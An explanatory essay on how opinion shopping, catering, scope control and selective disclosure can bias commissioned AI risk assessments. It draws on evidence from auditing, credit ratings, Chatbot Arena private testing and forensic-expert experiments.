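# Opinion shopping and advocacy bias in commissioned AI risk assessments

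## What are opinion shopping and advocacy bias?

Companies often need to convince outsiders of claims that outsiders cannot check for themselves, such as that the accounts are accurate, that a bond is safe to buy, or that a new mine will not pollute the river. They usually hire an independent expert and publish the expert's conclusion. Opinion shopping and advocacy bias can each make that conclusion more favourable than the facts warrant. A company engages in opinion shopping when it consults or considers several experts and uses the one whose conclusion is most favourable. Advocacy bias is the shift of an expert's sincere judgement towards the side that hired them.

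Opinion shopping and advocacy bias matter for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models now arrange outside assessments of the dangers those models pose. In a commissioned assessment, the AI company being assessed (the developer) arranges the work, chooses the assessor and usually pays. An assessor is any outside person or body that judges a developer's model, safeguards or practices.

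### An invented case

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in six weeks and wants an outside report on whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It sends a summary of its own test results to three assessors. The first says the results look borderline and that it would want eight weeks and a version of the model without safety training. The second will not give a view before testing. The developer hires the third, which thinks the model is well below the danger threshold and offers to finish in three weeks.

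The contract covers only biology, and only the version of the model that customers will get, with its filters on. It excludes the version the developer's own staff use. The assessor works carefully, and its thirty-page draft concludes that the model gives a novice no meaningful help, with two qualifications: testers got round the filters in 4 of 50 attempts, and three weeks was too short to be sure they had found everything the model can do. The developer, which has the right to edit the draft for confidentiality, cuts the passage on the filters because attackers could learn from it, and the remark about time because the contract terms are private. On release day, a twelve-page version with no false statements appears under the assessor's name.

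The case is hypothetical, but this kind of editing power is fairly common. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish.

### Five routes to a favourable report

Picking the third assessor was opinion shopping. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices listed companies' accounts, defines the term more narrowly, as the search for an auditor who will support an accounting treatment that suits the firm's reporting goals "even though that treatment might frustrate reliable reporting". The definition appears in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, a study of companies that change auditors. It depends on the client's motive, which is hard to observe. The developer may honestly believe that the first assessor is an alarmist and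 the third is sensible, and a client who wants a second opinion in order to get the answer right looks the same from the outside as one who wants a particular answer. Opinion shopping can therefore happen without any dishonesty by the client or the assessors, each of whom gave a real opinion. The client doesn't have to switch, either. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) also counts keeping an amenable auditor as shopping. The more assessors a client sounds out, the more positive the most positive opinion tends to be, even if none of the assessors is biased.

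Now suppose that the third assessor privately shared the first one's worry but sent a reassuring reply because it wanted the work. That is catering, in which an assessor softens its standard to win or keep a client. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) say in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this incentive arises wherever assessors depend on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff. A flat fee does not remove it, because an assessor may still suspect that the next contract depends on this one's findings (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). Catering is the route most likely to involve dishonesty, since an assessor that writes something it doesn't believe deceives the reader. But an assessor with two defensible thresholds can choose the more lenient one and say so openly without misleading anyone.

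An assessor with advocacy bias, by definition, believes the conclusions they publish. The third assessor's staff spend three weeks with the developer's engineers, hear the developer's account of each awkward result first, and come to find it convincing. One way to distinguish advocacy bias from catering is to imagine asking the assessor for a private opinion. An assessor who caters would give a gloomier answer than the published one, while one with advocacy bias would give the same answer. Penalties for lying would therefore do little to reduce advocacy bias.

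Scope control is the client's power to decide which questions, systems and evidence the assessor examines. In the invented case, the most important limit is that the contract, agreed before testing began, covered only the filtered model. Anyone who later gets past the filters will be using a model that no outsider has tested. Brundage and colleagues hold that an upper bound on a system's risk depends on testing versions without the safeguards. Scope control can also affect the choice of methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes early "external" audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and sometimes could veto bad results. It adds that these conditions favour quick, quantitative techniques over slower study of how people and systems interact. The client may control timing too, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers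 may commission one-off reviews more readily when they expect good news.

None of this requires bad faith. An assessment's scope may be narrow because of ordinary constraints such as cost, deadlines and security, or because lawmakers made it narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. It is dishonest, however, to present the answer to a narrow question as the answer to the broad one.

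When the developer cut material from the draft, it was practising selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable results and withholding the others. It could do this because it had a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from an assessor's published report. A developer can also withhold entire reports. It could commission all three assessors and publish only one report, or negotiate what Charnock and colleagues call an exit clause, which lets it block all the findings while the purpose and dates of the review still become public. The assessor can be honest in all of these cases. Whether the developer is honest depends on its reasons. Publishing a working method for getting past the filters is dangerous, but reporting that 4 attempts in 50 succeeded gives an attacker very little help. The developer would be dishonest if it cut that figure because it looks bad and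 claimed the reason was security.

### What an AI risk assessment contains

How far a client can bend a conclusion depends on the kind of work behind it. Much of that work is capability testing, which tries to find out what a model could help someone do if they misused it, in areas such as biology or cyberattack. Assessors give the model questions and long tasks, or they bring in specialists. OpenAI had subject-matter experts work through their own biological scenarios with a version of the model that refuses nothing, and score how much it would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. Drawing out a model's full ability takes skill and time, so a hurried test makes the model look weaker and therefore safer. Giving the third assessor three weeks, when the first wanted eight, would favour the developer even if nobody intended to bias the result.

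Assessors also test safeguards by attacking them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how testers write jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), wear down refusals over long conversations and look for cases where the safety rules conflict. If these attacks fail, the result is again ambiguous, because the safeguards may be strong or the attackers may have been weak.

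An assessor may instead review the developer's own risk report. The assessor can rerun selected tests, ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures anything beyond general microbiology, and trace the argument from the results to the claim that the model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum lists the faults that such reviewers find, including treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence and dismissing contrary data. It also concedes that documents show how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it works under stress.

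Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates fact generation (running the tests) from evidence analysis (judging what the company has reported), and doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills differ so much. A client can influence testers by controlling their time, their access and the version of the model they get, and can influence reviewers by choosing which documents they see. An embedded assessor, who works inside the developer with access to internal systems, can do both kinds of work and is harder to steer in either way, at least while the access lasts.

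A company audit resembles the review of a risk report, except that the auditor has a settled standard to apply. The auditor compares financial statements with written accounting rules and issues an opinion in one of a few standard forms. In the United States, an auditor with substantial doubt that a company can stay in business must issue a modified opinion instead of a clean one. If an auditor is too lenient, an inspector can later point to the rule that was broken. Frontier AI has few such rules. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria at the start of 2026, and in September Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report. Two competent assessors can disagree about what counts as "meaningful help" to a novice without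 either of them breaking a rule, which lets a developer shop for the more favorable opinion. Brundage and colleagues worry that flexible standards invite opinion shopping, but also that rigid ones turn into box-ticking that misses the real risks.

### Who pays, and access dependence

The fee is the most obvious source of pressure on an assessor, and different parties can pay it. The assessed company may pay, as in company audits and in the bond market, where the seller of a bond pays for its credit rating (an arrangement called "issuer-pays"). The users of the report may pay instead, such as insurers, investors or businesses that want to build on the model. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural payers because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But a published report is free to read, so each user would rather another user paid for it.

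Pooled funding means paying assessors from a common fund to which the assessed parties contribute, perhaps through an industry levy, so that an assessor's income does not depend on pleasing one client. Governments can pay assessors from taxes or do the testing themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, though Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists. Assessors funded by philanthropy don't need developers' money, but they depend on donors who may hold firm views about how dangerous AI is.

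AI assessors currently get most of their money from philanthropy and developers' fees. Many are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that their size leaves them vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it but has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

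Opinion shopping depends on who chooses the assessor, not on who pays. A developer that paid for an assessor assigned by a regulator or by lottery would have no chance to shop. Paying assessors from a common fund would not make shopping any harder if each developer still picked its own.

An assessor who takes no fee still relies on the developer for models, data and future invitations. This reliance is called access dependence. Some assessors decline OpenAI's payment, but they cannot test an unreleased model unless OpenAI provides it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says third-party evaluation is valuable because it is free from commercial and contractual ties, but also notes that evaluators need access and permission from developers. Permission to use non-public material usually comes in a contract, so an assessor can rarely have both that freedom and the access. Brundage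 and colleagues describe the result as implicit pressure to avoid findings that could put future access at risk. Where no law requires an assessment, a developer that falls out with its assessor can go without one, whereas a listed company must replace its auditor.

The pressure is stronger on some assessors than on others. Buck says that Redwood could lose its official relationships with developers and carry on, since little of its work depends on them. Embedded assessors have more to lose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It also announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The work done through that access depends on Anthropic, though METR's survival may not.

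### Why a lean is hard to prove

If 95 of 100 commissioned AI assessments were favourable, that figure alone would not be evidence of bias. The 95 models may have been safe, or developers with safer models may be more willing to let assessors in. Detecting bias requires comparing the assessments with a benchmark that the clients did not control.

One such benchmark is whether a company later has to restate its accounts. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* tracked changes in accounting estimates, the judgement calls inside company accounts, before and after companies switched auditors. Discretionary changes that raised reported income became larger and more frequent after a switch, and the companies that made them were more likely to restate their accounts afterwards. The restatements make it much harder to believe that the new auditors merely had better judgement, although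 a company in trouble might be prone both to switching auditors and to misstating its accounts.

AI catastrophes are hopefully too rare to test assessors' estimates in the same way. Suppose an assessor puts the yearly chance of disaster from a model at 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 100. A year without a disaster has a probability of 99.9% under the first figure and 99% under the second, so it hardly distinguishes them. It would take about 250 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by even ten to one. More modest claims can be tested sooner. If an assessor reports that a model's filters are robust, thousands of users will test them in the first week.

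A second assessor is another possible benchmark. A back-check is an independent repeat of part of an assessment to test whether the first was accurate. Brundage and colleagues propose something close to it, in which a separate auditor redoes the work with equivalent access. That access is hard to provide, because some published conclusions rest on private facts that the report leaves out, as Buck notes, and an outsider without those facts cannot repeat the assessment. A single disagreement also proves little, because the second assessor may be wrong, or may have had more time or a slightly different version of the model. Bias shows up as a pattern in which the assessor the client chose repeatedly reaches more favorable conclusions than the second assessor.

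Random assignment solves part of this problem. If a lottery decided which developers chose their own assessors and which had to accept an assigned one, the models in the two groups would be alike on average. A consistent gap in the conclusions would then be due to who chose the assessor, and investigators could detect it without knowing the truth about any particular model. They would still need later outcomes or a careful back-check to tell whether the chosen assessors were too soft or the assigned ones too harsh.

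## How can honest assessors still yield a biased published result?

Suppose five honest, competent assessors each score how dangerous a model is from 0 to 100, and the true score is 50. Their scores are too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds fall between 40 and 60. If the developer publishes only the lowest of the five, the published score will average about 38 even though every assessor was honest, because the developer has picked the score with the most favourable error.

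### The best of several honest scores

The size of this bias depends on the number of assessors, k, and the standard deviation of their errors, s. With two assessors, the more favourable score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias, so the bias is half the expected gap. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gap averages 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, and the bias is about 0.56s.

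With k assessors, the expected error of the most favourable one is s times the integral of x·k·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(k−1), where s is the standard deviation of each assessor's error, φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. This expected error is 0.85s for three assessors, 1.16s for five and 1.54s for ten. The early opinions matter most, since the expected error with five assessors is already three quarters of that with ten.

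Assuming that scores follow a bell curve affects the size of the bias but not its direction. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of a popular ranking of AI models, proves the general case. If a single score falls below x with probability F(x), then all k independent scores fall below x with probability F(x)^k, which is smaller whenever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The best of several scores is therefore higher on average than a single score, unless the scores never vary.

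The effect on the chance of meeting a pass mark can be larger than the effect on the average score. If the model in the example needs a score below 40 to be released, a single assessor would pass it 16% of the time, while at least one of five would pass it 58% of the time.

All this assumes that the assessors err independently, which is unlikely. They may run the same public tests, read the same documents from the developer and have the same blind spots. Each assessor's error then has a shared part and an individual part. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so the developer can't gain from it by choosing among assessors. If any two assessors' errors have a correlation of ρ, the individual part has a standard deviation of s√(1−ρ), and the bias from choosing is multiplied by √(1−ρ).

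| Assessors | Bias with independent errors | Bias with correlation 0.5 | Bias with correlation 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.40s | 0.18s |
| 3 | 0.85s | 0.60s | 0.27s |
| 5 | 1.16s | 0.82s | 0.37s |
| 10 | 1.54s | 1.09s | 0.49s |

Correlated errors among assessors make opinion shopping less effective, but they don't make the published score more accurate. If all five assessors missed a dangerous capability because each had three weeks to test the same filtered model, the developer would gain little by choosing among them, but all five risk scores would be too low.

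A developer may be able to shop for a favorable result while commissioning only one assessment. Some assessors consistently apply a stricter idea of "meaningful help" than others, and their past reports show this. A developer that can predict which assessor will be the most lenient can hire only that one, leaving no evidence that it shopped around.

### What a reader should infer from one pass

Many assessments end in a verdict instead of a score. If an assessor reviews 100 safe AI systems and 100 unsafe ones, and passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones, then 90 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones pass. A reader who sees that a system passed, and knows nothing else about it, should put the probability that it is safe at 90/110, or about 82%. This follows from Bayes' rule, which weighs how often each kind of system would produce the evidence.

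If each developer can try up to five assessors, who err independently, and show the reader any one pass, 67 of the 100 unsafe systems can produce a pass, because an unsafe system fails all five with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. Nearly all the safe ones can too. A system shown with a pass is then safe with probability 100/167, or about 60%. With ten assessors, that would fall to 53%, barely above the 50% the reader started with.

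The reader would learn far more from the complete record. Four passes and one fail would put the probability of safety at about 98%, while one pass and four fails would put it at about 0.1%. But a developer who is allowed to hide the fails can present either record as a single pass. Knowing just the number of attempts would also help. If developers stop at the first pass, a safe system needs 1.1 assessors on average to get a pass, and an unsafe one needs 3.4.

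Hidden shopping also harms developers who don't do it. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to have tried one assessor or to have had up to five attempts. A pass then implies a 69% probability of safety. If the reader knew that the developer had commissioned only one assessment, the probability would be 82%, but the developer has no easy way to prove this.

### Readers who take ratings at face value

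Economists have studied this problem mostly in credit ratings, which grade how likely a bond is to default. Many top-rated mortgage products collapsed in 2007 and 2008, and Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model attributes the emergence of upward bias in ratings to the growing complexity of the assets. Payment by issuers was another obvious possible explanation, but Skreta and Veldkamp pointed out that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without an obvious upward bias.

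Each agency in the model makes an honest, unbiased forecast of an asset's value. The issuer looks at several forecasts, publishes the highest and sells the asset. When the asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree and shopping gains the issuer very little. As assets become harder to judge, the forecasts spread out and the gain from choosing among them grows. Issuers could therefore have been free to shop for decades before they gained much from it. More competition makes the bias worse, because each new agency offers another chance of a favourable error.

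The result depends on buyers treating the published rating as though the issuer had no others to choose from. Buyers who knew k and s could subtract the average bias. The agencies' concern for their reputation would not help much, because they already report what they believe. An honest agency might even gain an undeserved reputation for leniency, since issuers publish only its optimistic mistakes.

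*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) also lets the agencies lie. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones sometimes do. The agency receives a private signal of the investment's quality, which is right more often than not, and then proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published. An agency with a bad signal can therefore cater to the issuer by proposing a good rating to earn the fee. But if the investment defaults, the agency's reputation suffers and it loses future business.

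The agency compares the fee with the loss it expects from inflating the rating. Suppose the fee is $1 million, a default on a highly rated bond would cost the agency $10 million in later business, and the bad signal implies a 15% chance of default. Inflating the rating would cost $1.5 million on average, so the agency stays honest. If a boom cuts the chance of default to 5%, the expected cost falls to $500,000, and the agency makes more money by inflating the rating.

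In Bolton and colleagues' model, some investors trust ratings at face value, while others understand the agencies' incentives. Agencies inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting, which Bolton and colleagues expect in booms, and when the issuer is a large or repeat customer. Reputation can keep agencies honest if failures are likely enough, and damaging enough to the agency that gave the good rating, so it restrains AI assessors less when the risk is a rare catastrophe.

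A second rating agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another rating to choose from, and trusting investors don't ask why they see only one. Bolton and colleagues find that a single agency serves the market better than two under a broad range of assumptions. When they extend the model to two periods, so that reputation arises from the agency's prospects of future business, the single agency always does better. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, reach a similar result by modelling the trade-off between reputation and fees. Both models leave out much of what competition might do, such as encouraging better methods, so these results don't imply that a monopoly is a good idea in general.

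Bolton and colleagues model both catering and shopping, and the two need different remedies. If the issuer has to pay before it learns the rating, the agency gets its fee either way and has no reason to inflate the rating. The issuer can still buy two ratings and hide the worse one, so Bolton and colleagues would also require every rating to be published. They add that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into accuracy, and suggest oversight of its methods.

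Agencies might also build a reputation by publishing ratings that nobody ordered. In a model by Fulghieri and co-authors (2013), an agency that issues unfavourable ratings of this kind shows investors that it can resist the temptation to inflate. Under certain conditions, these unsolicited ratings make rating standards stricter overall.

### Readers who know about shopping but cannot see it

In *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015) assume that every credit rating agency reports truthfully and every investor reasons correctly. They find that shopping can still survive if investors cannot see which agencies the issuer has approached.

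In the first version of the model, investors can see that an issuer has bought a rating, but not the rating itself. If an issuer buys two ratings and publishes one, investors assume the other was low, because the issuer would gain by showing a high one. Issuers therefore publish any rating better than the worst possible one, and investors conclude that an unpublished rating is the worst. Economists call this "unraveling". Investors end up knowing all the ratings even though no rule forces issuers to publish them.

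When purchases of ratings are hidden, investors can't tell whether an issuer with one published rating bought only that one or bought two and withheld the other. They therefore can't assume that a missing rating was bad, and the unraveling toward full disclosure stops.

Sangiorgi and Spatt illustrate the temptation with a project that costs 1. A good project returns 2 and a bad one returns nothing, and 40% of projects are good. Each rating is right 90% of the time. If investors take a single high rating at face value, the project is worth 1.71 to them. It is worth 1.96 with two high ratings, but only 0.80 with one high and one low. That is less than it costs, so nobody should carry it out.

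An issuer whose first rating is high can secretly buy a second. If the second is also high, the issuer publishes both and gets the higher price. If it is low, the issuer hides it and sells a project worth 0.80 at the price for a single high rating. The secret purchase can raise the price but can't lower it, so it is worthwhile unless the agency charges too much.

Investors expect this and pay less for any project with only one published rating. In one of the paper's examples, issuers with a high first rating buy a second 68% of the time. Projects with a single published high rating then fail about 29% of the time, compared with 14% if issuers never hid a rating, and their price drops to about 1.43. Investors break even on average, but an issuer that bought only one rating gets 1.43 for a project worth 1.71, and some issuers carry out projects they know are worth less than they cost.

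Informed readers can therefore correct for the average error, but they can't recover the missing information. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) provides some evidence that investors make this correction, finding that they demand higher yields on bonds with upward-biased ratings. A regulator deciding whether to allow a particular AI model is in a worse position than an investor with many bonds, because a discount that is right on average may still lead the regulator to approve a dangerous model or delay a safe one.

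The key assumption is that investors do not know whether a second rating exists. If ratings were free, every issuer would get all of them, investors would know this, and a missing rating would again look bad. A missing rating would also look bad if investors could see which agencies an issuer had contacted, which is the theoretical case for a public register of commissioned assessments. This reasoning only works if a missing result has no innocent explanation. An AI developer might withhold a report because it describes how to make a weapon, and in that case readers could not safely assume that the verdict was bad.

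The agencies in the model also benefit from keeping contacts private, because secrecy makes an extra rating more valuable to the issuer and lets the agency charge more for it. Sangiorgi and Spatt compare this to an exam where students may report only their highest score, so they resit too often and the testing body collects the fees.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Evidence of selective disclosure in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by how much people like their answers. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses against other models. A model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of the votes between them, excluding ties. Developers could test several versions of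 a model in private and publish only the best result, which is the situation the best-of-k calculation describes. However, the site measures popularity rather than danger, and its operator is not a commissioned assessor.

Singh and colleagues assembled records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The published records left out private tests, so the team also collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions on the main leaderboard to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories. A model can be wrong about who made it, so the counts are approximate. Including a separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with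 27 versions then released one model, which entered the leaderboard in second place.

How much this raised the score is less clear, because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions. They simulated the effect instead, and their paper gives two inconsistent figures. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, while a summary box reports about 100 points from 10. By the best-of-k calculation, the lower figure implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the higher one about 65 points.

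The operator, LMArena, disputed both the size and the meaning of the gain. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. A rough check supports the operator's estimate if luck is the only source of the gain. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, chance moves a score by about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high, which is equivalent to winning about 52% of votes.

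An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes luck from real differences between versions. If one of 27 versions really is better, a developer that finds and releases it has improved its product and deserves the higher score. This is a good objection to treating the whole simulated gain as bias, provided that the developer releases the same version it tested. The objection doesn't apply to shopping among assessors, because hiring a more lenient assessor doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

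The researchers also tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score. For the identical copies, the higher score was 8.5 points above their average. That is much closer to the operator's estimate of the gain than to the simulated ones, though one pair is too few to establish the typical gain.

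Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge in their paper, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as a privilege that only some developers knew about, while LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. Equal access would make the contest fairer between developers but would not remove the bias from the published scores.

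Unlike a written risk assessment, an Arena score keeps changing after a model's release, because visitors continue to vote and their votes move a lucky score back towards the truth. Singh and colleagues also wanted the site to publish every private score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. By April 2026 the operator, now called Arena, had adopted milder rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. The site marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after release. Those votes can correct the released version's score, but the scores of discarded versions remain private.

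## Do lawyers and expert witnesses lean towards the side that hires them?

The calculations about choosing the best of several scores assumed that each assessor's errors average out to zero. That assumption fails if working for a company makes an assessor think better of it. All the company's assessors would then lean towards it, and hiring more of them would not average out the error.

Much of the evidence comes from courtrooms, where two sides often hire separate experts to answer the same question. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) summarises field studies in which opposing experts assessed the same sexual offenders with the same risk tests. The scores tended to favour the side that had hired the expert. But the lawyers may have chosen experts who already leaned their way. Researchers have to assign experts to sides at random to find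 out whether being hired changes an expert's judgement.

### Forensic experts scoring the same files

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk tests, in return for scoring offenders' files at $100 per file. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 signed up and 108 came back three weeks later to do the scoring. A retired lawyer spoke to them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. The experts believed they were working on a large live case, but they were all scoring the same old files.

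One of the tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), requires judgements such as whether someone is "superficially charming". On the three main files, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's, out of a maximum of 40. Across all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. Six points can matter in court, because 30 is the usual threshold for calling someone a psychopath.

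The largest effect size Murrie and colleagues report is 0.85, meaning that the average scores of prosecution and defence experts differed by 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts. The groups still overlapped considerably, and a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* adds that not every expert in the study showed the bias.

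The other test, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and past convictions, and the hiring side mattered less. The difference was statistically significant in only one of four cases, according to a summary reposted by RSOL Wisconsin as *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). Stricter scoring rules therefore seem to help, but an expert who follows them exactly can still choose how to present the score, such as which comparison group to mention. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that how they reported and interpreted Static-99R scores differed with the side they usually worked for.

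After the experiment, the researchers sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias. Public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. Neither experience nor specialty predicted how far participants leaned towards the side that hired them.

### What random assignment rules out

Ordinary data on lawyers are hard to interpret because lawyers choose their area of law, the side they take within it, their firm and their clients, as Eigen and Listokin (2012) point out in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* For example, a lawyer who thinks most patients' claims against doctors are weak may go to work for insurers. This lawyer will sincerely believe that the insurers are usually right, but the job will not have caused that belief.

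Random assignment meant that neither side could choose sympathetic experts, and both groups should have started with about the same mix of harsh and lenient scorers. A later gap too large to be chance must therefore come from the assignment or from something that came with it, such as the lawyer's 15-minute talk.

The experiments don't imply that clients rarely hire experts who already lean their way. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About 9% would take death penalty cases for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. They opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 68% who would work for anyone. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. In an ordinary market, a client can find an expert who already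 leans its way and then shift that expert's opinion a little further. A randomised experiment measures only the shift, so it may understate the total bias.

A gap between the two sides also doesn't show which of them is wrong. A commissioned assessment usually has a client on only one side, so the relevant measure is how far its assessor's conclusions are from those of a neutral assessor. That distance will be smaller than the full gap if both sides lean towards whoever hired them.

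### Auditors and hired advisers

Auditors are a closer match for AI assessors than lawyers are, since their job is to be neutral about the company that pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US firms five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. In half the questionnaires the auditor's client was the company, and in the other half it was an outside investor thinking of buying in. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

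That is a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations, less than half the largest one in the forensic experiment. The auditors also estimated the correct figures, and the lean towards the company in those estimates was not statistically significant. But the pressure was extremely weak: the client was fictional, and the auditors never had to justify their answers. Many also had reason to be on guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice. This may be why approval was so low in both groups, when the great majority of real audits end in a clean opinion.

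In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues tested whether money was responsible. Each experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side. They read the same packet about an invented company and negotiated its sale. Each adviser also gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had estimated. An adviser who was only exaggerating to help the client should have dropped the exaggeration in the private valuation.

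In the first of the two experiments, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers greatly underestimated their own bias. They thought their role had lowered their valuation by only $130,000, but it was about $4.2 million below the professors' valuation.

Some of these advisers received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some the prospect of future business from the client. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private valuations. In the other experiment, everyone received a flat fee, and the sellers' advisers still gave higher valuations than the buyers' advisers, at $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than those who spent a few minutes getting to know them, but the difference was not statistically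 significant.

Money may still matter. Each experiment had only 56 advisers split among six conditions, or about nine per condition, so only a large effect would have been visible. The future business was also worth at most $10. The results do suggest that some of the bias would remain without the financial incentive, because advisers paid a flat fee, with a bonus for accuracy, still leaned towards their clients.

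### Law students and practising lawyers

Lawyers have to argue for their clients and also advise them honestly on the chance of winning. Eigen and Listokin studied students at four US law schools who had taken part in moot courts, which are mock appeals in which students usually don't choose their side. Afterwards, the students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured their side. Believing in the case didn't seem to make them better advocates, since the more overconfident students got lower marks from their writing instructors.

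Those students had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case over several weeks. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found a similar effect within 40 minutes. He had 391 law students argue an insider-trading case in class in groups of three, with one student for the government, one for the defendant and one as judge. About 50% of the students who had argued for the government then predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the judges. With the judges as a rough neutral benchmark, the government's side leaned by 10 percentage points and the defendant's by 20, although with groups of this size it is uncertain how the 30-point gap divides between the two sides.

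Spamann points out that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students being unaffected. He also showed some students a reminder that they were now giving an opinion as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect, but there is little sign that telling people to be neutral is enough to remove the bias.

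Practising lawyers have years of training in keeping advocacy and advice separate. *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments, two of them on lawyers, with 3,104 people in total. In each of those two, 200 lawyers imagined being hired for a trade secrets dispute, half by a chemical company and half by the former employee it was suing. The researchers then told them about good and bad things the employee had done and asked whether each reflected his true self.

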